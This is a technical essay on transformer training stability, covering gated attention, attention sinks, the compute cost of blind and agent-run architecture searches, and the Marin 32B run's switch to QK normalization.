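Gates are also much older than either paper. Qiu and colleagues trace them to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and to highway networks in 2015. Gates entered the feed-forward blocks of transformers in 2020 and have since become standard there. Several designs for linear attention, which omits the softmax to reduce computation, also contain gates; the earliest that Qiu and colleagues cite is FLASH, from 2022. Because these designs have no softmax, their gates were probably not added to deal with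 softmax sinks. In 2025, "Forgetting Transformer" added a gate to the output of softmax attention and reported a large improvement in performance.

According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers had used gates widely and successfully but had done little to examine their effects beyond the original intuition. So by 2025, multiplying an attention layer's output by a sigmoid was an ordinary thing to try.

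Diagnosis has since helped a team decide when to use the gate. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied models that start training with unusually small random weights. Small starting weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one of 1.5 billion. The researchers measured first-token attention in the larger model and found that small starting weights had raised it by about 11 percentage points, so they added the published gate. The gate lowered the loss by about 0.047 with small starting weights, compared with about 0.004 with ordinary ones.

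A sweep of gates at ordinary settings would have found almost nothing in this model. A sweep that combined every gate with every size of starting weights would have found the effect, but someone would have had to think of varying both together, which the measurement gave Hang and colleagues a reason to do.

### Whether the sink stays away in long texts

Laboratories have since built the gate into large models with very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, reports that Qwen3.5 has it in its full-attention layers, which make up a quarter of the total. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report that the gate is in 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a million-token window. They note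 that Moonshot published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of sinks.

Rizwan and colleagues' own experiment does not fill the gap, because they trained models of about a million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens. First-token attention was 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it, but the three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so they call the result inconclusive. The gate's average factor was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen model, so the tiny models had not learned to close it. They have set their criteria for testing large released models. The gate passes if first-token attention stays below 5% at every length and fails if it exceeds 20% at any length.

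Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained matched pairs of models with and without the gate. At 2.8 billion parameters, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 14.7% to 1.1%. They also tested 410-million-parameter models on texts of about 8,000 tokens, where the first token received 0.8% of the attention without the gate and 0.1% with it.

The low figure for the ungated model is misleading. When Kim and colleagues gave it texts twice as long, its first-token attention fell by almost half, but the average share of attention on its strongest sinks stayed at 5.8%. The sinks had partly moved to other tokens. In the gated model, that share was about 0.2%. Testing for sinks at a million tokens would therefore require checking the whole text.

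The gate also seems to shrink sinks without always removing them. When Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token at various places, it received only about 4% to 9% of the attention in the gated models, compared with 18% to 24% in the ungated models. It was still the strongest sink in the gated models in 71% to 99% of cases, depending on its position.

Qiu and colleagues (2026) found weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has the gate, than in the other large models they examined. Its largest activation was 38.5, compared with values above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B, an older model without the gate. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that sink-like states appear, collapse and reappear across the 16 full-attention layers of Qwen3.6-27B at several text lengths. If that model kept Qwen3.5's gate, sinks can persist in some form in gated models.

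Gating does not always remove attention sinks. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), both versions of a 124-million-parameter model that relied on a gate alone kept a sink on the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that gating removes sinks but criticizes the lack of a standard way to measure how well. The results are strong up to 8,000 tokens, but it is unknown whether they hold at a million.

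### Was the sweep really blind?

Qiu and colleagues may have known what kind of fix to look for. They cite the 2023 paper that named attention sinks, later studies of where sinks and massive activations come from, and Bondarenko's gate, which they call the work closest to theirs. Someone who had read these papers could have guessed that a gate on each head's output would let the head contribute nothing. In that case, the sweep mainly confirmed an idea that came from other researchers' inspection of model internals. The blind laboratory in the earlier thought experiment is not allowed to read such measurements, so it would not have had this hint.

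The breadth of the sweep is weak evidence against this, since a team that already favoured one position would still test the others for comparison. SwitchHead is better evidence because its single-expert version lowered perplexity to 5.808, and researchers who knew nothing about attention sinks could have noticed this and wondered whether other gates would do better. The Forgetting Transformer shows that another group was gating the output of softmax attention at about the same time.

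A blind search would also have had good odds. Of the 11 gated variants that Qiu and colleagues compared in their main experiment, eight had a lower perplexity than the best enlarged model without a gate. At that rate, a laboratory that picked gates at random would need fewer than two trials on average to find a useful one, and a diagnostic could hardly shorten the search. These odds are for lowering perplexity, and they apply only to a laboratory that had already decided to try gates in the attention layer. The researchers stress-tested only gates on the heads' output, so the odds of finding a stabilizing gate may be lower.

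Gated attention therefore counts as a training remedy found by a sweep, and inspection was probably unnecessary. Diagnosis produced the formula first, in June 2023, nearly two years before the sweep, but this did little to bring the gate into large models. Bondarenko's group said that limited compute had shortened its larger tests, and it could not show how the gate behaved over trillions of tokens, whereas Qiu and colleagues had the compute to do so.

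Inspection may still have affected which gate people use. A laboratory that wanted a small gate as well as good scores might have chosen the smallest in the sweep, which multiplies each head's values by a single factor, adds only 0.2 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.808. That laboratory would probably have kept much of the sink without knowing it, since the model with the larger value gate still gave the first token 29.7% of the attention.

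## What blind search costs and what automated search has found

Qiu and colleagues found gated attention with a sweep that few research groups could afford. Since then, language-model agents have begun to run sweeps by themselves, so each trial takes much less human time. Whether automated sweeps could replace inspection depends on how much compute a trial needs and whether the failure appears in trials that use little compute.

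### The price of a trial

The usual estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count. Each run in the Qwen team's main comparison trained 2.54 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens, so it took

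$$6 \times 2.54\times10^{9} \times 4\times10^{11} \approx 6.1\times10^{21}$$

operations. The comparison had 15 runs, four without a gate and 11 with one, for a total of about $9.1\times10^{22}$.

Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025, so training it took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations. The whole sweep therefore used about 3% as much compute as training Kimi K2, and newer models such as Kimi K3 probably took more. The table converts the figures into processor time, assuming that an Nvidia H100 sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak.

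| Training | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run in the main comparison | $6.1\times10^{21}$ | 4,200 |
| All 15 runs | $9.1\times10^{22}$ | 64,000 |
| One 1.7-billion-parameter stress test, 400 billion tokens | $4.1\times10^{21}$ | 2,800 |
| Two 1.7-billion-parameter runs, 3.5 trillion tokens each | $7.1\times10^{22}$ | 50,000 |
| One 8-billion-parameter run, 400 billion tokens | $1.9\times10^{22}$ | 13,000 |
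| Kimi K2 | $3.0\times10^{24}$ | 2.1 million |

The 15 runs used settings at which the ungated model trained normally, so they could show only that gates improve scores. The evidence that a gate suppresses loss spikes came from the two long runs, which together used nearly four-fifths as much compute as the entire comparison. The stress tests at high learning rates exposed an instability with about a ninth of the compute of one long run. The team gathered both kinds of stability evidence separately, after it had chosen the gate on other grounds.

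The failure that led Google to QK normalization appeared at around 8 billion parameters. At that size, a trial on 400 billion tokens takes three times the compute of one of the Qwen runs, because training takes six operations per parameter per token. Teams also tend to train larger models on more text. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and an 8-billion-parameter trial takes 64 times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter one.

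Blind search takes less compute when the failure appears early. Google's loss diverged after a few thousand steps, and with batches as large as ViT-22B's, a 5,000-step trial at 8 billion parameters would take about $4\times10^{21}$ operations, less than one Qwen run. If the failure appears near the end of training, each trial has to run almost to the end to reproduce it. Thirty full trials at 8 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens would take about a fifth of Kimi K2's training compute. Thirty trials on a smaller model would take far less, but at ordinary settings the unmodified model and all thirty variants would look stable.

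### Evolutionary search before agents

Researchers automated blind search years before language models could write training code. The usual method was evolutionary search, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, trains each one briefly, and builds the next generation from the best.

In *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers*, Liu, Brock and colleagues (2020) searched for a replacement for both the normalization layer and the non-linear function that follows it in image networks. Their program built candidates from simple operations such as addition, multiplication and the variance of a group of values. It scored each candidate by training small versions of several image networks with it, briefly and on small pictures, and measuring their accuracy. Using several networks kept the search from favoring layers that suit only one.

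Most random combinations do not train at all, so the program discarded candidates that were still close to guessing after 100 steps. It also had a filter for stability. It deliberately adjusted a network's weights to make the gradient norm as large as possible, and threw out any candidate whose gradient norm exploded. One of the winning layers, which the group named EvoNorm-S0, computes

$$\frac{x\,\sigma(vx)}{\sqrt{s^2(x)}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

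where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $s^2(x)$ is the variance within a group of values, and $v$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The numerator multiplies the input by a gate, and the denominator is a normalization.

EvoNorm is good evidence of what a lab could do with blind search. The search tested for instability using the gradient norm, a symptom, without looking at any activations, and it found a combination of gating and normalization. However, people had put the sigmoid and the variance on its list of operations, and the search used image networks, which have no attention logits.

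A year later *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied evolution to the whole transformer. The search started from a standard transformer, written as a program of elementary operations, and mutated it. It trained each variant as a small language model for a fixed amount of compute and selected on validation loss, so instability counted against a design only if it appeared within that budget. The search could in principle have normalized the queries and keys, but instead it added a small convolution there, which mixes each query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. It also squared the output of the ReLU function in the feed-forward blocks. So and colleagues reported that at 500 million parameters their design reached the same quality as an older architecture with a quarter of the training compute.

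Reported gains like this often fail to carry over to other codebases. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the transformer in one codebase on the same language tasks. Most made no meaningful difference, and they suspected that many of the original gains depended on implementation details. A laboratory that tries published changes one by one should therefore expect most of them to fail.

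### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent improve nanochat, his small open project for training language models. In the version he later released, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, a person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent edits about 630 lines of training code, trains a small model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

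Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut training time by 11% on a larger but still fairly small model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?*, a blog post by gu-log, reports that training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and that the search ran on a 12-layer model and the changes carried over to a 24-layer model.

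One of the 20 concerns QK normalization. Blockchain News, summarizing Karpathy's post of 9 March, lists a scale multiplier that the agent added to his "parameterless QKnorm" to sharpen attention. Karpathy's version had normalized the queries and keys without the learned factor $g$ that Henry and colleagues included when they introduced the method in 2020, and attention was spread too thinly as a result. Someone who plotted the attention weights would probably have noticed, but the agent needed only the validation loss. Blind search thus repaired a flaw that an expert had missed in code he had tuned by hand.

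Twenty successes in 700 attempts is a rate of 1 in 35, one of the few published figures for how often a proposed change works. It is a poor estimate of the chance of fixing a particular failure, because the average gain was about half a percent and the agent could keep any change that lowered the loss, whereas a team with a diverging run needs one specific effect. If the same rate applied, a blind search with trials as large as the Qwen team's would need 35 trials on average, which together would use about 7% of Kimi K2's compute.

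Kahn notes that some critics saw little in autoresearch beyond AutoML, an older family of automated tuning methods that includes evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search as it used to exist was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. He was more reserved on Hacker News, writing that his agent seems to "default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning" unless it gets more specific instructions. Another commenter there argued that Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for tuning settings, would have found most of the changes much faster.

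In the same discussion, Karpathy described a second round, which cut the time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours and produced changes to the architecture as well as tuning. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. Two of the additions that helped, the "smear gate" and the "backout" connection, came from that project.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speed record

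In the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition behind modded-nanogpt, entrants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. The competition started from a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which had cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. The first 20 mostly applied known techniques, including QK normalization and the squared ReLU from Primer. A third of the later records contained an idea that originated in the speedrun.

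Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four shallow or moderately deep, though not clearly different from the average recent human record. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring an attention-window setting, an error that people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the four successes or how much compute they used.

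Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that language models struggled to reimplement speedrun improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents set new records. The company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks on a speedrun track that counts training steps instead of time. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps. Claude reached 2,930, at a time when the best human entry was 2,990. The agents completed about 10,000 runs in 14,000 processor-hours, less than a quarter of the processor-hours estimated for the Qwen team's 15 runs.

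The agents were good at sweeping settings and combining methods, but they kept needing ideas from people. Claude's final recipe relied on a method called Contra-Muon, which Claude found in a public submission after the researchers had restarted the agent. The researchers also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

By August the same company had removed the internet access and most of the supervision. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts on the same track, some lasting more than a week. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a claimed human record of 2,600. To claim a result, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change.

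Repeated runs matter because a long search will turn up changes that look good only by chance. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking good in a single run, 650 useless changes will yield about 32 apparent improvements. METR (2026) saw this in six agent runs published in July, each with a budget of up to $10,000. All the apparent progress made by two older models disappeared when METR retrained their final versions. Eight repetitions are practical when a run takes minutes, but repeating one of the Qwen team's runs eight times would have taken more than half the compute of their whole comparison.

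| Agent experiment | What the agents could change | Effort | Best result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, as Kahn reports it | The training code | About 700 experiments | 11% faster training | None |
| Prime Intellect, May | Optimizer, schedules, starting weights | About 10,000 runs | 2,930 steps | 2,990 steps |
| METR, July | The whole recipe | Up to $10,000 per agent | About 1.5% faster | About 1% per $2,500 of labour |
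| Prime Intellect, August | Mainly the optimizer and related settings | 153 attempts by 18 models | 2,726 steps | 2,600 steps |

METR's agents could change the architecture, so their experiment comes closest to a search that might have found one of the four remedies, but they mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely permutations of a few numbers, and the speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR's estimate of the human cost is rough, because it rests on interviews with two contributors and on guesses by a language model. METR's agents also started from a recipe that other agents had already improved. Both Prime Intellect experiments kept the architecture fixed, so an agent there could not have added QK normalization or a gate.

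People who hold many speedrun records also use diagnostics. One contributor with 18 records told METR that he mostly looked through the validation text and the model's weights for an anomaly, such as a weight that had gone to zero, then formed a hypothesis and tested it. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor recommends working backwards from the data, since anyone who reads papers and applies them will have the same ideas as everyone else. He gives the example of looking closely at how the model's last layer predicts an odd web address the second time it appears in a text, which led him to widen the attention windows after training. These improvements increased speed rather than fixing instability, but they also came from diagnosis.

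Agents can also follow this route. In the August experiment, Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a very high loss of 4.79. It built a small artificial problem, measured the angle between the optimizer's steps and the gradient, and found them almost perpendicular, so the steps made hardly any progress. Its repair lowered the loss to 3.57, still worse than the 3.31 it had with Muon. The agent also used a simulation to look for better numerical coefficients for Muon, but the ones it designed did slightly worse in training than the originals. The company's researchers report that agents did not do this systematically, but that it often led to a better understanding when they did.

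Cheap automated labour thus lowers both the cost of a diagnostic ($d$ in the earlier model) and the human part of the cost of a trial ($c$). The cost of processor time remains, and it already made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, although METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had 32 processors available at all times.

### Failures that need scale

Karpathy expects large laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This works for changes that help a little at every size. A fix for a failure that small models do not have shows no benefit in the first round, so the agents have no reason to promote it.

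Gated attention shows how small the measured benefit of a useful fix can be. The speedrun has had a sigmoid gate on each attention head since 2025, and the contributor who added it knew that it reduces the attention sink. He estimated that it saved half a second, or 0.4%, of a run that took about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. An agent that saw only the time would have struggled to tell this from noise. In the Qwen team's run on a trillion tokens at a high learning rate, a model with the same kind of gate trained, while one without it diverged.

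Muon is a more serious example. It first appeared in the speedrun's third record, and METR classes it as a breakthrough because Kimi K2 and other very large models later adopted it. So a contest on a tiny model found a method that works at scale. But when Moonshot trained its largest models with Muon, attention logits climbed, which made QK-Clip necessary. The speedrun could hardly have revealed this problem, because its models trained for minutes and its recipe had included QK normalization since the early records, so the logits could not grow in the same way. Even Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter test model had recovered from the climbing logits without help.

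Short runs add a separate problem. A reader in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that a change could speed up the first five minutes but make the final loss worse. Another reader answered that a search can extrapolate the learning curves and return to abandoned candidates later. This would help with changes that take longer to show a benefit, but not with Chen and colleagues' time bombs, whose loss curves look healthy until late in training.

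A careful blind search can compensate by using high learning rates to make small models fail on purpose. An agent could do the same, but these experiments gave agents no reason to because they all rewarded speed. Prime Intellect's researchers say they are not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would scale or be used in real training. Published agent searches have not gone beyond small models, and laboratories disclose little about what their agents do on larger ones.

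### Agents that already know the fix

An agent's success at finding a remedy is also weak evidence that blind search would have found it, because the agent has probably read about that remedy. QK normalization, z-loss, soft-capping and gated attention all appear in papers and public code from before 2026, often next to measurements of the failures they prevent. The blind laboratory in the earlier thought experiment would therefore break its rule if it used a current agent.

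METR distinguishes a direct and an indirect form of this contamination. In the direct form, a model may have seen later versions of the code it has to improve, which researchers can avoid by starting it from the latest record. In the indirect form, it may know relevant ideas from the wider literature, which is much harder to exclude. When METR started agents from the speedrun's twelfth record, which took about five minutes to train, it found that the models' training data had contaminated the results.

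Removing internet access does not prevent agents from recalling published methods they saw in training. In Prime Intellect's August runs, almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled methods in the literature. The agents may have recalled these ideas, or the ideas may be easy to reach from the starting point. The same ambiguity applies to the missing scale factor in Karpathy's code. The agent may have tried a multiplier because it lowered the loss, or because it had seen many implementations of QK normalization that include one. A clean test would need an agent whose training data ended before October 2020, and the language models of that time could not run experiments.

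For known failures, the source of a remedy hardly matters in practice to a laboratory that wants a stable run. An agent that remembers four remedies can try all of them on a small model in an afternoon. Failures with no published remedy are harder, such as the one Moonshot met when it combined Muon with latent attention. In one phase of its May experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The stronger models used in August faced no such rule, and none of their 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method.

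## Diagnosing a failing run while it trains

A laboratory can compare dozens of small models, but when its largest run starts to fail, it has only one model and must choose a remedy quickly. Marin's developers published a detailed record of making such a choice. In 2025 the loss of their 32-billion-parameter language model began to spike, and they tried several remedies for the symptoms before adding QK normalization, which other laboratories had been using for more than two years.

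### The Marin 32B run

In their retrospective on the run, Marin's developers explain that they gave the model the same dimensions as Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, with 64 layers of 40 attention heads, but replaced its QK-normalized attention with the plain attention of Meta's Llama 3. They knew about QK normalization but thought they could do without it, because their own 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion parameters had trained stably.

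The new model used z-loss from the start, according to *Tootsie 32B*, an early progress report. It therefore had a remedy for drifting output logits but none for growing attention logits.

Each training step covered 8,192 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. The loss spiked much more often than it had in the smaller model. The project trains in the open, so outsiders could see the loss curve. Some told the team that the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team reasoned that a spike did no harm if the loss soon returned to its earlier trend, which it did for about 70,000 steps.

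Marin's team first tried to stop the loss spikes at about step 56,400. Training programs usually clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Marin's limit was 1.0, but a typical gradient norm in this run was about 0.2, so a gradient almost five times the usual size passed through unchanged. The team had noticed that the spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients, so it lowered the limit to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

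Clipping the gradient doesn't directly limit how far the weights move, because the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient before using it. At step 72,233 the team began to clip the update, which is the change Adam makes to the weights. The program tracked the average and standard deviation of the update norm over the last 128 steps, and shrank any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average. This may have made the spikes less severe but did not prevent them. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, who worked on the OLMo models, the team also had the program skip such updates altogether. The team then accidentally switched off update clipping between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, and suspects that this made the instability worse.

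Around step 80,000 the loss spiked and did not come back down to its previous level. The jump was small, but it worried the team more than the earlier spikes had. Marin's informal account from June 2025 says "I dunno why" about the failure to recover. More spikes followed despite all the clipping.

The team then tried to rescue the run without changing the model:

- It skipped the step at which the bad spike had occurred.
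- It rebuilt Adam's internal state from the last good checkpoint, a repair it called "necromancy". This also gave the clipping rule a valid history of update sizes. The gradients were stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes came back.
- It kept the weights and replaced Adam with Muon. The loss looked better at first, but Muon spiked a little later than Adam had, and eventually the loss began to climb steadily. The team abandoned the trial and thinks that Muon needed more tuning.

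Finally, the team added QK normalization. It kept the weights and optimizer state from step 80,000, inserted the normalization into every attention layer, and raised the learning rate from a low value back to normal over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers were now computing different weights from the same queries and keys. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the informal account, which is 200 to 300 steps. This recovery was probably less complete than it looked, since the learning rate was still rising and a low rate temporarily lowers the loss. Better evidence came later, when the loss settled slightly below its old level and the spikes disappeared for the next 80,000 steps, or 2.7 trillion tokens.

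### Why clipping the updates wasn't enough

The team had high hopes for update clipping because update spikes always came before loss spikes. This order alone is weak evidence of what caused the loss spikes. Only the weights and the batch of text change between steps, so a sudden rise in the loss must come from an unusual batch or a bad update.

The informal account cites earlier research that had found the same order and traced it to a cause. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) studied fast spikes in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Wortsman also led the work on small-scale proxies, which covered slow divergence.

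Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ is a running average of the weight's gradient $g$, $u$ is a running average of $g^2$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. At every step Adam replaces $u$ with $\beta u + (1-\beta)g^2$. With the common setting $\beta = 0.999$, $u$ mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. If the gradients have been small for a long time and suddenly grow, $u$ is far too low, and Adam divides by too small a number.

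Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.001 for thousands of steps, then jumps to 0.1 and stays there. With $\beta = 0.999$ for the running average of squared gradients and the usual decay of 0.9 for $v$, the running average of gradients, the first update after the jump is 3.3 times the size of the updates before it, and the eighth is 6.4 times.

To detect this, the researchers computed for each layer

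$$R = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\!\left(\frac{g^2}{u}\right)}$$

which is close to 1 when $u$ is accurate. In the layer that turns patches of the image into vectors, $R$ spiked one to eight steps before 28 of the 30 loss spikes they detected. The probability that a loss spike would fall in such a window by chance was only 1%. They found no such relationship in the other layers, so the measurement identified a place in the network as well as a moment in training.

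Since $u$ always includes the latest $g^2$ with weight $1-\beta$, $R$ can never exceed $1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$, which is about 32 for $\beta = 0.999$ and about 3 for $\beta = 0.9$. This fits the paper's finding that lowering $\beta$ removed the spikes, although lowering it too far slowed learning. The paper's preferred remedy was to divide a layer's learning rate by $R$ whenever $R$ exceeds 1. In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, this removed the instability and gave higher accuracy than gradient clipping.

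The group also found that spikes became more frequent with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. More spikes were therefore to be expected in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run than in its 8-billion-parameter run, which also used a batch about three to eight times smaller. It is less clear that Marin's spikes had the same cause as those in the CLIP models. The cause in the CLIP models was in a layer that language models don't have, and Marin's team didn't report $R$ for any layer. The team's clipping rule compared the size of each update with the sizes of recent updates, and didn't test whether Adam's estimate of the squared gradients was out of date.

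Clipping unusual updates also does not change ordinary ones. If Marin's query and key vectors had grown long, even an update of ordinary size may have been too large. That would explain why the spikes continued despite every limit on unusual updates, but nobody has tested this explanation on this model.

### How the team chose QK normalization

All the countermeasures were responses to symptoms in the loss, the gradient norm and the update norm. Neither account mentions measuring the attention logits, the attention weights or any other activation. The project keeps many public logs, so someone may have plotted these activations, but the team doesn't cite such a plot as a reason for the switch.

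The retrospective supports the choice of QK normalization with reports from the OLMo team, Google DeepMind and others that it gives large models a lot of protection against loss spikes. The informal account describes adding it as what everyone else had already learned to do. The team also argued by elimination that the fault lay in the attention layers, because rebuilding the optimizer state and replacing the optimizer had both failed. But those failures point only to the weights in general, which include those of the embeddings and feed-forward blocks. The evidence that the attention layers were at fault came from the success of QK normalization.

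That evidence is fairly strong. Restarts without QK normalization failed within a few thousand steps, while a restart from the same weights with it ran for 80,000. The slow rise in the learning rate lasted only 1,000 steps, so it can't explain the difference. The OLMo 2 comparison that Raschka describes in *QK-Norm* is more confounded. Still, the restarts don't prove that Marin's attention logits had exploded, because QK normalization would reduce the effect of a bad update to the query and key weights even if the logits had been ordinary until then.

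Marin's team therefore behaved much like the blind laboratory in the earlier thought experiment. It watched training-wide metrics, tried one published remedy after another, and ended up with a stable model. QK normalization's reputation rested partly on inspection of model internals by Google's ViT-22B group, but the published loss curves are enough to show that the method works.

A shortage of people may explain why nobody looked further. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the project was down to one full-time research engineer by June, who on most days kept the run going alone while working mainly on other things.

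Measuring the logits would have taken little compute. Logging them during a large run is hard, but the team had already stopped the run and had a saved checkpoint, so it could have passed a few texts through the model with slower code. Each head computes about 8.4 million logits for a text of 4,096 tokens, but the program would have had to record only the largest one in each of the 2,560 heads. Values in the thousands would have been a reason to try QK normalization immediately, and ordinary values a reason to look elsewhere.

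Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* examines saved checkpoints in this way and suggests that shrinking embeddings and outlier values in the early layers might both have destabilized a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A team in the middle of a failing run would still have had to test these possible causes.

### Earlier warnings

A signal one to eight steps before a spike leaves enough time for a program to shrink an update, but not for a person to decide what to do. Huang and colleagues tested a measure on a model with a planted rounding fault, and it gave much earlier warnings.

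The fault set the last few bits of certain bfloat16 numbers to zero. Setting the last three bits to zero, for example, turns 1.1015625 into 1.0625. This always rounds toward zero, so the errors don't cancel over time. If the random error in each step is ten times as large as this bias, random error dominates for the first 100 steps. But the total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total random error grows only with its square root, so after 10,000 steps the total bias is ten times as large as the total random error. Huang and colleagues expected the accumulated bias to push the weight updates into a few directions.

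To measure this, they took the change in a weight matrix over a fixed number of steps and calculated its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the strength of the change in each of several perpendicular directions. They summarized these values as

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal singular values give 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2.

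Their most sensitive signal applies the same formula to the product of the query and key weights, using the main part of its change:

$$\Delta W_Q\,W_K^{\top} + W_Q\,\Delta W_K^{\top}$$

Anson and Aitchison's formula for the change in the attention logits contains the same expression, multiplied by the token vectors on both sides. So the signal indicates how the logits are about to change, and a program can compute it from the weights alone, without modifying the attention code.

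| Signal | First clear change | Warning before the loss diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the query-key product | About step 5,000 | About 17,000 steps |
| Change in the weight matrices | About step 13,000 | About 9,000 steps |
| Loss | About step 22,000 | None |

At Marin's batch size, 17,000 steps would be about 570 billion tokens, enough time to stop, inspect a checkpoint and test several remedies.

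The evidence for these lead times is one faulty run and one healthy run. Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. False alarms are a real risk because healthy updates are also concentrated in relatively few directions, and a team training a new model has no healthy run for comparison. The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size in further runs, and the attention signal stayed in its normal range. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an alarm that goes off in one healthy run out of five would still have a 26% chance of staying silent through six.

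The same result makes it doubtful that the monitor would have helped Marin. The attention signal responded to a rounding fault but not to changes in the learning rate or batch size, which may well have contributed to Marin's spikes. In mixture-of-experts models, a second monitor responded to those settings. It measures how evenly the router, which picks the experts for each token, spreads its probability over them. Higher learning rates and smaller batches made the spread less even, while the rounding fault left it normal until the loss diverged. Together, the two monitors could distinguish rounding faults from problems with the learning rate or batch size, but Marin's model had no router for the second one to measure. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one type of fault in each category.

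Symptom signals sometimes give early warning too. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* reports that in nearly all of the language models it trained with very low-precision numbers, the gradient norm grew uncontrollably before the loss spiked. Plotting the gradient norm would have been enough to predict those failures, but not to locate their source.

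### What diagnosis adds when the remedies are well known

By 2025 a team could reasonably add QK normalization without measuring anything. Ai2 lists Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it, and the Marin team's main regret was not testing it sooner. Diagnosis is more useful for telling a team whether it needs QK normalization. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and 70-billion-parameter trial were stable without it, and Marin's retrospective notes that Meta appears to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. Mukherjee, in *QK norm*, adds that Arcee's AFM-4.5B also does without it, but concludes from Marin's trouble that a team can't be sure in advance that it won't need it. Since QK normalization can harm performance on long texts, a team that could see its attention logits staying small would have a good reason to leave it out.

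Diagnosis also matters when the popular remedy doesn't work. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues trained a CLIP model in a simulated 8-bit number format, and the loss diverged. Clipping the gradient didn't help, and neither did the popular remedy, normalizing the queries and keys. They had measured the average size of the values in each block of a CLIP model and found that it grew large in the later blocks, which is a problem for numbers with so few bits. Multiplying each block's output by learned factors that start at zero kept the values small, and the 8-bit model trained.

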